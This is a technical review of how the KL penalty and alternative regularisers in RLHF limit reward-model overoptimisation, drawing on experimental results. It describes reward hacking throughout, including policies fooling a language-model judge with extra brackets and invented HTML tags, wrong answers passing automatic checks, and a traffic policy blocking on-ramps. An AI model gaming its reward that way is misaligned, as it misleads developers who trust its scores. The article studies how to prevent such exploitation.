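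The shape of the policy can differ too. In the simplest case, the program stores a separate score for each response and follows the exact gradient of the expected reward. Each score then changes at a rate proportional to the response's current probability. If two responses have equal, above-average rewards but one is 100 times as common, its score initially rises 100 times as fast. The logit policy would multiply both probabilities by the same factor. Early stopping therefore holds back rare, overrated responses more than the KL penalty does, but this protection weakens as training continues.

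*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* measured how far a trained policy fell short of the optimum, the logit policy. It used a known reward, the output of a sentiment classifier, and estimated the logit policy's reward by reweighting many samples from the reference. After two million training samples, the number used in the main experiments, the trained policy still earned clearly less reward than the logit policy at the same divergence. Longer training closed most of the gap. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) gives one reason for slow progress. When a reward model gives most of the policy's responses to a prompt nearly the same score, the gradient of the penalised objective almost vanishes.

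Some developers go in the other direction and periodically replace the reference with the current policy. If each round reaches its optimum, the policy after k rounds is proportional to

π0(y)·exp(k·r̂(y)/β),

so ten rounds at β = 1 give the same policy as one round at β = 0.1. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) derives this equivalence and finds that it holds in experiments for the proxy reward. The true reward, however, was significantly higher with resets than with a lower β, so the path of training mattered as well as the nominal temperature.

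A developer can check the temperature after training by plotting log(π(y)/π0(y)) against the proxy reward for several responses to one prompt. For a logit policy, the points lie on a straight line with slope 1/β. If the points do not lie on a line, the bound on movement does not apply. The bound on harm still applies if β is replaced with the measured proxy gain divided by the measured divergence.

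Suppose a developer sets β = 0.5, but a bug disables the penalty, and the policy ends up with a proxy gain of 3 at a divergence of 60 nats. The ratio of gain to divergence is 0.05, so the limit on harm for sub-Gaussian errors is 10σ², rather than the σ² calculated from the configured β.

### The role of β in direct preference optimisation

DPO, which fits the policy directly to human comparisons, turns the logit formula round, so that a response's implicit reward is β·log(π(y)/π0(y)) plus a constant, and inserts this into the Bradley–Terry formula. For each pair, let m be the amount by which training has raised the log-odds of the preferred response over the other one. The loss is

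−log logistic(β·m).

Here β determines how far the policy must move to fit a given preference. If 95% of raters prefer one response, the implicit rewards must differ by log 19, or 2.9, which requires m = 29 at β = 0.1 and m = 5.9 at β = 0.5. But most datasets contain only one judgement per pair, so the preferred response has won 100% of the time. The loss then keeps falling as m grows, so no finite m minimizes it, whatever the value of β. Yang and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Fisch and colleagues in which DPO's implicit rewards tend towards infinity, often leaving even preferred responses with almost no probability.

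Training can also stall too early. A pair's weight in the gradient is proportional to logistic(−β·m), which starts at 0.5 and shrinks as m grows. Suppose the reference makes the worse response exp(10) (about 22,000) times as likely as the better one. At β = 0.5, by the time the policy gives both equally often, the weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.007 and the loss from 0.69 to 0.007. Yang and colleagues show that a policy can therefore reach a low loss while still favouring the response people like less.

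*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) adjusts β separately for each training pair, so the finished model has no single temperature.

Even when β is constant, the temperature restricts a DPO policy very little. For any β, every policy that gives all responses a positive probability is the logit policy for its own implicit reward. The formula therefore always holds, but s is now the error span of the implicit reward. If that reward grows without limit during training, s/β can too.

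## What happened when experiments varied the KL penalty?

To see whether a policy exploits a proxy reward, researchers have to measure both the proxy and the true reward many times during training. Human ratings are too expensive for this, so many experiments use a large "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labels the comparisons used to train a smaller proxy model, and later scores the trained policy's answers. This set-up measures how far the policy exploits differences between the two models, but it can't detect where the gold model's scores differ from what people want.

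### The first measurements

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) introduced the setup that later experiments followed. The gold model had 6 billion parameters, and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. The researchers used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They then optimised policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the proxies, using best-of-n sampling and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

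With either method, the gold score rose at first and later fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence and the initial policy scores zero, the fitted curves are

best-of-n: gold score = d·(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d·(a − b·log d),

where a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back at zero at d = a/b, which is four times the divergence. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at log d = a/b − 1 and is back at zero at log d = a/b, or 7.4 times the divergence. If training peaks at 30 nats, the formula predicts that the policy becomes worse than the reference only at about 220 nats.

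The researchers found these formulas by trial and error, and the reinforcement learning curve cannot be right near zero, where its slope is infinite. They chose the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the scores up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the gold score peaked later and higher. Gao and colleagues attribute b mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. The larger policy gained less from training than the smaller one, but peaked at almost the same divergence and almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

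Most of these runs had no KL penalty. The researchers varied β in one set, where the policy and the proxy each had 1.2 billion parameters. A penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but did not measurably change the gold score. Runs with a penalty moved along the same gold curve and settled at an earlier point, so the researchers compare the penalty to early stopping.

The theory predicts the proxy result, because no policy with the same divergence has a higher proxy reward than the logit policy. That argument doesn't involve the true reward. The gold score stayed the same, so all of the extra proxy reward was overstatement. The paper warns that the finding could be sensitive to training settings. PPO also discourages large departures from a recent version of the policy, so even the runs with β = 0 were somewhat restrained.

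### What later experiments confirmed and revised

The gold score also rises and then falls with newer algorithms. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) trained a half-billion-parameter policy without a KL penalty. Their proxy agreed with the gold model on 85.7% of pairs. Averaged over five runs, the gold score under PPO peaked at a gain of 1.20, when the proxy had gained 2.35 and the divergence was 27 nats. Under GRPO it peaked at a gain of 1.27, when the proxy had gained 2.80 and the divergence was 39 nats. A KL limit tuned for one algorithm would therefore stop the other too early or too late. Gao and colleagues found earlier that reinforcement learning needs far more divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement, and advise against using KL to compare methods.

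Overoptimisation can occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning curve to results from DPO and similar methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 as the true reward. The curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Discouraging long answers changed the trade-off between divergence and win rate but did not prevent overoptimisation, and may have made it worse.

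Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) looked for one, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score grew with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80% for √M and 57% for M.

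The curve comes from a simple model in which every response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ. A policy with divergence K then gains at most

σ·√(2·min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where p is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. If p = 1, divergence beyond 7.1 nats adds nothing to this limit with 600 comparisons, and the threshold is 13.3 nats with 300,000. Five hundred times as much data therefore justifies only about 6 more nats.

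This theorem motivates the curve but doesn't fully explain it. The theorem assumes independent rewards, so a comparison gives no information about responses outside it. The experiment, however, tested the proxies on new prompts, where they could only succeed by generalising. The proxy in the theory is also the best possible estimate given the data, so excess divergence has no benefit but does no harm. For the gold score to fall, the proxy must be wrong more systematically.

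Aouad and colleagues also tested the logit policy directly, by reweighting 8,192 sampled answers per prompt in proportion to exp(r̂/β), and found the same pattern. But reweighting 8,192 answers cannot produce a divergence above log 8,192, or about 9 nats. The reinforcement learning runs of Wang and colleagues peaked at three to four times that.

The comparison of the KL penalty with early stopping has held up less well. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann and colleagues trained models of three sizes to follow general instructions, with and without the penalty. They stopped every run early, based on its win rate during training, and the models with the penalty still won 4 to 9 percentage points more often. Some of this lead may come from tuning, since they tried several values of β and kept the best, but the result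 suggests that the penalty can do more than early stopping does.

### Resetting the reference

The same paper contains the most direct test of whether β determines the outcome. Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using GRPO without its division by the standard deviation. They used an 8-billion-parameter gold model to label about 278,000 pairs and to judge the final summaries against reference summaries. Some runs kept the original reference policy throughout, while others replaced it with the current policy every 200 steps.

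| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

For the 1B model, the researchers tried fixed penalties from 0.03 to 0.08, and none matched the resets. A lower β should have done just as well, since i rounds with resets have the same optimum as a single run at β/i. The earlier finding that resets gave a higher true reward at a similar proxy reward comes from comparing a run with resets at β = 0.3 to one without resets at β = 0.06, both after 1,200 steps. Keeping the original reference and lowering the penalty to β/i in round i beat a constant β but also fell short of the resets.

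If both runs had reached their common optimum, they would have produced the same policy and the same true reward. At least one must have stopped elsewhere. Policies with the same average proxy reward can differ widely in quality. For example, a policy that always gives good answers that deserve their score of 1 has the same average as one that gives worthless answers scored 0 half the time and exploits scored 2 the other half. How much a run exploits the reward therefore depends on which policy it actually reaches during training, not just on the optimum set by β.

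The equivalence assumes an exact KL penalty, but Ackermann and colleagues added a software library's standard estimate of it to the loss. If that estimate is k3, as is usual with GRPO, the equivalence is only approximate. In the earlier example with invented sources, one round of k3 at β = 0.5 gives flawed answers 75% of the time, and five rounds at β = 2.5 give them 68% of the time. A difference between the optima may therefore explain part of the gap, but it wouldn't explain why no fixed β did as well.

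The researchers explain the result using the gradient of the expected reward, which measures how the reward responds to small changes in the model's parameters. After each reset, the gradient became large and the proxy reward rose quickly. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient shrank and the proxy became better at predicting the gold model's preferences between the policy's answers, so the next round began where the proxy was more accurate. Longer rounds gave better results, as this explanation predicts.

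Unlike resets, the older remedy collects new labels between rounds to retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculated from their curve that k such rounds would add b·d·log k to the final gold score, if the constants stayed the same and the distances d added up. Ackermann and colleagues kept the old reward model, so this calculation doesn't explain their result.

The advantage of resets was also uneven. They made no difference for the largest Qwen model, hardly changed DPO's results, and did no better overall than a fixed penalty on the instruction-following task.

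### Penalising the gradient

If small gradients go with an accurate proxy, a developer could penalise large gradients directly. Gradient regularisation maximises

E[r̂(y)] − γ·‖∇J‖²,

where J is the expected proxy reward, ‖∇J‖ is the length of its gradient and γ sets the strength of the penalty. At each step, the program computes the gradient, moves the parameters slightly along it and computes the gradient again on the same answers. The difference between the two gradients shows in which direction the gradient grows, and the program then steers away from that direction. In the mathematics experiments, this raised the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which is small compared with the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the answers.

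The theoretical argument is that two answers that mean nearly the same thing should have close true rewards, so if the proxy scores one far above the other, perhaps because of its formatting, it must be wrong about at least one of them. A policy at a sharp peak of the proxy reward produces such pairs often, while one on a broad plateau rarely does. Suppose the true rewards of similar answers differ by at most 0.1, but in 10% of the pairs drawn from the policy, the answers are similar and their proxy scores differ by more than 2. The paper's bound then implies that the proxy's average prediction loss is at least 0.025 above the minimum. For comparison, random guessing has a loss of 0.69.

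The proof assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, but text has neither. It also assumes that the true reward changes gradually between similar answers. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may fail in mathematics, where one changed digit makes an answer wrong. They add that the method could favour a broad region in which the proxy is consistently wrong.

A simple case shows another limit. Suppose a policy chooses between an ordinary answer and an exploit that the proxy scores higher by Δ, and gives the exploit with probability p. If the program stores a separate score for each answer, the squared gradient is

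2·p²·(1 − p)²·Δ².

At p = 1/2 this equals Δ²/8, so doubling the score gap quadruples the penalty on the way to the exploit. The KL penalty depends only on how rare the exploit was under the reference, so the more the proxy overrates the exploit, the less the KL penalty deters it. But the gradient penalty falls back to zero as p approaches 1, so a policy that always produces the exploit incurs none. Gradient regularisation may keep training from reaching an exploit, but it does not bound the harm at the optimum.

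Training is also slow to leave flat regions, where the proxy gives the policy's answers nearly equal scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves a lower bound on the training time needed for a given gain in reward. The bound grows as the inverse cube root of the variance of the proxy's scores for the initial policy's answers, so a variance a thousand times smaller makes it ten times higher, whether those answers are good or bad.

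The method did well on the instruction-following task. GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the training preferences and also judged the final answers against reference answers.

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No regularisation | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Reference resets with a KL penalty | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
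| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The 1.5B figures come from one of three repetitions of the whole process, from supervised fine-tuning onwards. Across the three, the KL penalty won between 25% and 39% of comparisons and gradient regularisation between 28% and 40%, so win rates depended more on the repetition than on the method. Resets did best in the repetition with the most accurate reward model.

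### A judge that can be fooled

The largest effects of regularisation appeared on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In some runs, a program checked the final answer. In others, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters scored the policy's response from 1 to 5, given the problem and the correct answer. All runs also rewarded the correct format. The table gives the accuracy on test problems.

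| Method | 0.5B, program | 1.5B, program | 0.5B, judge | 1.5B, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regularisation | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.05 | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Without regularisation, the policy learned to exploit the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags, and the larger policy's accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. With a KL penalty, its accuracy rose to 55.5% instead.

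The worst-case bounds don't explain this protection. The judge's mark was worth up to 2 points, so a wrong answer could be overrated by 2. At β = 0.05, the bound on movement allows an answer to become exp(40) times as likely as it should be. The simple bound on harm, s²/(8β), is 10 points, which is more than the scale's full range of 2. The penalty probably worked by steering training away from tricks the policy would otherwise have found.

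The comparison between the two kinds of regularisation is less certain. Ackermann and colleagues took β = 0.05 from their earlier experiments without tuning it for mathematics, and a better β might reduce gradient regularisation's 12-point lead. They didn't tune the strength of gradient regularisation either, but they tried two learning rates for it and chose the higher one. The paper also reports repeated runs only for the 0.5B policy, not for the 1.5B policy.

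### Entropy without a reference model

The standard logit rule has a uniform reference, so the closest test of ordinary quantal response in RLHF is to replace the KL penalty with an entropy bonus. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, did this with Pythia models on the Reddit summarisation task. They divided the bonus by the length of the response, so that the training reward was

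r̂(y) − (β/length)·log π(y).

With a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, at which KL-penalised training works well, the 1B model overoptimised at every strength of the bonus. At a tenth of that rate, training raised the model's win rate from 30–35% to about 50%, with or without the bonus. For the 2.8B model, no run beat the starting model even after the researchers lowered the learning rate to 5·10⁻⁸. A KL-penalised run with the same number of steps gave strong results at a learning rate 20 times higher.

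Entropy also rose in the runs that overoptimised and fell in the successful ones. One possible explanation is the uniform reference, which makes the bonus favour unfamiliar strings, on which the reward model is least reliable. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, random text has an entropy of 10.8 nats per token, while fluent text might have about 1. At β = 0.05, the length-adjusted bonus is 0.54 for random text and 0.05 for fluent text. A penalty towards the original model instead discourages unfamiliar strings.

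The bonus may also have been too weak. Dividing by length gives a 50-token summary at β = 0.05 an effective temperature of 0.001, far too low to limit a sizeable reward error. A stronger bonus would restrain the policy more but also pull it harder towards random text. When Çağatan and Akgün penalised entropy instead, the 1B model no longer overoptimised, but the 2.8B model either learned too little or still overoptimised.

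The same objective works well offline. The paper shows that SimPO, a successful method that uses no reference model, can be derived from length-adjusted entropy regularisation. SimPO trains a model on a fixed set of comparisons and never on the model's own new answers, which may partly replace the restraint of a reference model.

A KL penalty didn't always prevent overoptimisation in these experiments either. Çağatan and Akgün show two KL-penalised runs that differ only in β, where one had a high win rate and the other overoptimised. They report that small changes in β can make this difference, and that the right value varies between models trained on the same data. The divergence from the reference also wasn't a reliable warning of collapse. In the entropy runs, both model sizes ended at almost the same divergence, but only the larger one collapsed.

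### Rewards that a program can check

Many reasoning models now learn from automatic checks, which compare an answer with a known solution or run code against tests. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 teams reported in 2025 that they had dropped the KL term for such tasks to let the model move further from its starting point, while the Kimi K2 team kept it for stability.

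The school mathematics results support dropping the KL penalty when the grader is reliable. When a program checked the answers, the penalty hurt the smaller model and made little difference to the larger one, but it prevented a collapse when a language model was the judge. The subject was the same in both cases, so the penalty's value depended on the grader.

Training can have unwanted effects even when the reward checks answers correctly. On MATH, a harder set of problems, the accuracy of a model trained without regularisation rose from 11.7% to 15.2% on the hardest group of questions in the first 250 steps, then fell to 14.3% by step 1,000. Its accuracy on the easiest group kept improving slightly. Ackermann and colleagues call this a form of reward hacking, even though the reward was for correct answers. With gradient regularisation, accuracy on the hardest group reached 16.2%.

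Checks can also accept wrong answers, such as code that passes the available tests but fails on other inputs. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies this case, assuming that the check never rejects a correct answer. It proves that no method relying only on the policy and the check's verdicts can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also losing correct answers. The training record would be the same if the correct and incorrect answers among those accepted were swapped, so any change that removes errors in one case would remove correct answers in the other. A KL penalty uses no further information, so the result applies to it.

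The penalty still preserves the reference's ratio of correct answers to wrong answers that the check accepts, an effect that is lost when the penalty is removed completely. Suppose the reference gives correct answers 20% of the time, accepted errors 5% and rejected answers 75%. The check gives a reward of 1 to everything it accepts and 0 to the rest, so the logit policy multiplies the weights of correct answers and accepted errors by exp(1/β). At β = 0.25, correct answers rise to 76% and accepted errors to 19%. As β approaches zero, the shares approach 80% and 20%. At every temperature β, there are four correct answers for each accepted error, and the share of correct answers never falls below the reference's 20%.

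When β is zero, every policy that gives only accepted answers has the maximum reward, even if all of those answers are errors. Even a small penalty would select the policy that keeps the reference's proportions of accepted answers, but only if training reached the optimum. That may take a very long time when β is small. The argument also fails if the check scores errors higher than correct answers.

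Moya and colleagues analyse how training proceeds without a penalty. Wrong answers that the check accepts contribute to the gradient in proportion to how common they are, so they can reinforce themselves. An update that favours correct answers over rejected ones may favour these accepted errors even more, because the same parameters affect both. Together, these effects can raise the check's score while correctness falls, as happened in the paper's language-model experiment. The result about regularisation is a theorem rather than a measurement, so it doesn't show how much a particular β would reduce cheating by a coding agent.

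### The measured results side by side

The true results below use different scales, so they are comparable only within the same task.

| Setting | β or KL divergence | Proxy result | True result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, 1.2B policy and proxy (2022) | Several values of β | Higher at a given KL with a penalty | Gold score at a given KL unchanged |
| PPO, 0.5B policy (2026) | β = 0, peak at 27 nats | +2.35 at the peak | +1.20 |
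| GRPO, 0.5B policy (2026) | β = 0, peak at 39 nats | +2.80 at the peak | +1.27 |
| Summaries, Pythia 1B, fixed reference | β tuned between 0.03 and 0.08 | Similar to resets after 1,200 steps | 62.2% wins |
| Summaries, Pythia 1B, reference resets | β tuned between 0.2 and 0.4 | Similar to the fixed reference after 1,200 steps | 78.1% wins |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B, entropy bonus | No KL term | Overoptimised in every run | No better than before training |
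| School mathematics, language model as judge | β = 0 | Judge's score climbs sharply (0.5B) | 20.7% correct (0.5B), 1.9% (1.5B) |
| School mathematics, language model as judge | β = 0.05 | Judge's score rises more moderately (0.5B) | 24.2% correct (0.5B), 55.5% (1.5B) |
| School mathematics, program as judge | β = 0 | Based on the same correct answers, plus format | 52.1% correct (0.5B), 72.9% (1.5B) |
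| School mathematics, program as judge | β = 0.05 | Based on the same correct answers, plus format | 44.2% correct (0.5B), 72.4% (1.5B) |

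## Do other penalties or reward corrections give a stronger limit?

The KL penalty rises only with the logarithm of how much more likely a response becomes, so a policy can still exploit rare errors with only a small penalty. It also leaves the wrong reward in place. Researchers have tried using a penalty that rises faster or correcting the reward, usually by lowering scores that look uncertain. These methods still need some information about the reward error, but each needs a different kind.

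### The chi-squared penalty

If C is the coverage coefficient, the average of π(y)/π0(y) over the new policy's responses, then C − 1 is the chi-squared divergence between that policy and the reference. A developer can penalise it in place of the KL divergence and maximise

E_π[r̂] − (β/2)·(C − 1).

With the factor of 1/2, the two penalties nearly agree for policies close to the reference. Let σ² be the variance of the reward error under the reference policy. Overstatement is the average of (π/π0 − 1)·(e − E₀[e]) over the reference's responses, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

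overstatement ≤ σ·√(C − 1).

The trained policy scores at least as well as the reference on the penalised objective, so its proxy gain is at least (β/2)·(C − 1). Harm is overstatement minus the proxy gain, and therefore

harm ≤ σ·√(C − 1) − (β/2)·(C − 1) ≤ σ²/(2β).

The KL penalty gives the same final formula, but only for sub-Gaussian errors. Here the errors only need finite variance, which allows many heavy-tailed errors, and the bound does not depend on the average of exp(e/β). An error of size e with frequency p adds at most p·e² to the variance. The reference produces the string of gibberish with probability 10⁻²⁰, and the reward model overrates it by 10. At β = 0.1, the bound for this example is 5·10⁻¹⁸, compared with 5.4 under the KL penalty.

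A developer can also check this condition more easily. If no error can exceed 1 and the developer finds no errors in 30,000 checks, the variance is below about 0.0001 with 95% confidence, so at β = 0.01 the harm is at most 0.005.

### Linear growth and its price

The optimal policy under the chi-squared penalty is

π(y) = π0(y)·max(0, 1 + (r̂(y) − c)/β),

where c makes the probabilities sum to 1. A response's probability now grows linearly with its score instead of exponentially. If R is the range of the proxy reward, no response can become more than 1 + R/β times as likely. At R/β = 10 this factor is 11, compared with up to about 22,000 under the KL penalty.

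As long as no probability has reached zero, c is the average proxy reward under the reference, and the true reward changes by exactly

Cov₀(r∗, r̂)/β,

the covariance of the two rewards under the reference policy, divided by β. If the proxy is positively correlated with the true reward there, lowering β keeps raising the true reward until some response disappears. Under the KL penalty, the covariance changes as the policy moves, and the true reward can turn down much earlier.

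In the earlier example, 98.9% of answers were ordinary, 1% were excellent (true and proxy rewards of 1), and 0.1% were exploits (true reward of −1, proxy reward of 5). The true reward was 0.009 under the reference. Optimizing with the KL penalty never raised it above 0.0095, while optimizing with the chi-squared penalty raises it much further.

| Temperature (chi-squared penalty) | Excellent | Exploits | True reward |
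|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 2.0% | 0.6% | 0.014 |
| β = 0.1 | 10.9% | 5.1% | 0.058 |
| β = 0.015 | 67% | 33% | 0.333 |
| β = 0.005 | 18% | 82% | −0.64 |

Excellent answers start out ten times as common as exploits, and with linear growth the exploits multiply only about five times as fast. Below β = 0.015, no ordinary answers remain, and lowering β further replaces excellent answers with exploits.

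If the covariance is negative, the penalty only reduces the harm. In the example with invented sources, where 1% of answers had a true reward of −1 and a proxy reward of 2, the share of flawed answers at β = 0.5 rises to 5%, compared with 36% under the KL penalty, and the harm is 0.04 instead of 0.35.

The chi-squared penalty limits rare good responses as strongly as rare bad ones. Suppose one response in a million is worth 1, all others are worth 0, and the reward model scores them correctly. A policy with a KL penalty gives the good response half the time at β = 0.07, but a policy with a chi-squared penalty does so only at β = 0.000002. At that β, the bound on harm is 250,000·σ², which is useful only if the reward model is almost perfect.

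### χPO

Huang and colleagues turned the chi-squared penalty into a training method, χPO, by changing one line of DPO. DPO treats β·log z as the implicit reward of a response y, where z is π(y)/π0(y). χPO uses β·(z + log z) instead. The term z comes from the chi-squared penalty and log z from a KL penalty of the same strength. They include the KL term because the optimal policy under the chi-squared penalty alone can give a response zero probability, and that response's reward then can't be recovered from the policy.

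Suppose 95% of raters prefer response A to response B, and B keeps its reference probability. To fit this preference at β = 0.1, DPO has to make A about six trillion times as likely as it is under the reference, while χPO has to make it 27 times as likely.

The guarantee compares χPO with any other policy. Let C be that policy's coverage coefficient, and let ε be the root-mean-square error in the fitted reward differences between pairs of reference responses. Ignoring constants, χPO's true reward falls short of the other policy's by at most

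ε·√C + β·C + ε²/β.

The middle term is the loss from caution, and the last is the loss from exploiting errors. At β = ε/√C, the total is of order ε·√C. With rewards between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.01, that is about 0.014 for C = 2 and 0.1 for C = 100. For C = 10,000 it is 1, which guarantees nothing because the loss can't exceed 1 anyway.

The developer doesn't need to know where the errors are, but the model class must contain the optimal policy for the true reward, and raters must follow the Bradley–Terry formula. The number of comparisons needed grows exponentially with the range of the true reward. If one response is far better than another, raters almost always pick it, so their choices reveal little about how much better it is. The best β depends on C. Because the developer doesn't know C, the guarantee grows with C instead of √C.

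Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on Reddit summaries, using a one-billion-parameter Pythia model. GPT-4o judged the summaries, and the win rates are averages over three runs.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

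The difference between χPO and DPO at the standard setting (first row) is within the margin of error. χPO's advantage appears when training runs too long or β is too low. Part of this advantage is expected, because χPO adds a second penalty at the same β and its policies stayed much closer to the reference. The experiment shows that χPO tolerates a badly chosen β, although it still lost 8 points between the second and fourth pass at β = 0.05. It does not show that χPO beats a well-tuned DPO.

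### Correlated proxies

The covariance formula suggests requiring only that the proxy correlate with the true reward on ordinary behaviour. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this condition. The definition excludes rewards that were never reasonable proxies, such as the negative of the true reward, but allows arbitrarily large errors on behaviour that never occurs under the reference policy.

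Their main theorem is a lower bound on the true gain. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the reference. If we measure each reward in its own standard deviations there, then

true gain ≥ (1/r)·[proxy gain − √((1 − r²)·(C − 1))].

The proof splits the standardised proxy into r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward. By Cauchy–Schwarz, no policy can raise the average of the remainder by more than √(C − 1). The remainder's weight shrinks as r grows, so a stronger correlation justifies a weaker penalty.

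To use this bound, a developer needs to know r, and estimating it from samples can be misleading. In the three-response example r is 0.25, but any sample without exploits gives an estimate of 1, and the formula then sets the penalty to zero.

### Penalising states as well as actions

Unlike a chatbot's single answer, an agent's actions change the situations it faces later. Laidlaw and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated diabetes patient. The true reward is the patient's health, but the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step chooses actions close to the reference policy's, yet the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. They prove that in such settings, almost any penalty on action probabilities fails to guarantee a lower bound on the true gain.

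Laidlaw and colleagues instead penalise the divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures, which record how often a policy reaches each state and takes each action there. These measures have no simple formula, so the researchers train a second neural network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart and estimate the penalty from its output. The table gives the median true reward over five runs at the best penalty strength for each method.

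| Task | Reference | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on actions | Chi-squared on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.6 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −47.6 |
| Tomato-watering robot | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 9.17 |
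| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as on actions |

Without a penalty, the traffic policy raised its proxy reward, average speed, by blocking motorway on-ramps, so cars waiting there never got through. Replacing the KL penalty on actions with a chi-squared penalty made little difference in any task. Penalising states made a large difference in the glucose and tomato tasks, and in the pandemic task a KL penalty on states alone did best, at −10.24. In RLHF, the chi-squared penalty's lead of 0.13 is smaller than the spread of 0.27 between the KL runs.

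States and actions coincide in RLHF only when the model gives a single answer. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two kinds of penalty to differ for language models that hold long conversations or use tools.

### Pessimistic rewards

A developer can also lower the reward itself wherever it is uncertain. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, replace each response's score with a probability distribution p over its possible rewards. An adversary may shift this distribution towards low values, at a cost of β times the KL divergence from p. The worst case is

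r̃(y) = −β·log E_p[exp(−r(y)/β)].

If p is normal, this equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. The developer then trains the usual KL-penalised policy on r̃.

In practice, p often comes from an ensemble, a set of separately trained reward models. Developers already combine the models' scores by taking the average, the minimum, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. The formula gives the average as β goes to infinity and the minimum as β goes to zero. For a normal distribution, it gives exactly the average minus 1/(2β) times the variance.

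Suppose eight of ten models score an exploit at 5 and the other two score it at −1. The average is 3.8 and the variance is 5.76.

| Temperature | Pessimistic reward r̃ | Average minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| β = 5 | 3.09 | 3.22 |
| β = 1 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| β = 0.5 | −0.20 | −1.96 |
| β = 0.1 | −0.84 | −25.0 |

At low temperatures, the variance rule gives a reward far below any model's prediction, whereas the exact formula never goes below the lowest score. The exact formula also gives a small minority of models a lot of influence. If a fraction q of the models score a response at L or lower, then exp(r̃/β), the response's weight relative to the reference, is at most exp(L/β)/q.

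If all ten models score the other responses correctly, using r̃ in the three-response example at β = 0.5 cuts the share of exploits from 95% to 0.06% and raises the true reward from −0.95 to 0.07.

Hahami and colleagues show that a standard Bayesian approach, which treats RLHF as inference and averages over the possible rewards, gives a reward of β·log E_p[exp(r/β)]. This is never below the mean reward, so uncertain responses gain reward. The minus sign in a pessimistic correction therefore comes from the decision to guard against the worst case, not from uncertainty alone.

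### Errors that every model shares

Pessimism works only if the spread of p reflects the real error. If all ten models score the exploit at 5, the variance is zero and r̃ is 5 at every temperature. At β = 0.5, the policy again gives exploits 95% of the time. Combining scores reduces the error specific to each model, but not the error they all share. Models trained on the same comparisons are likely to share mistakes, especially if the raters preferred the wrong answer. Hahami and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Eisenstein and colleagues that found shared failures in ensembles.

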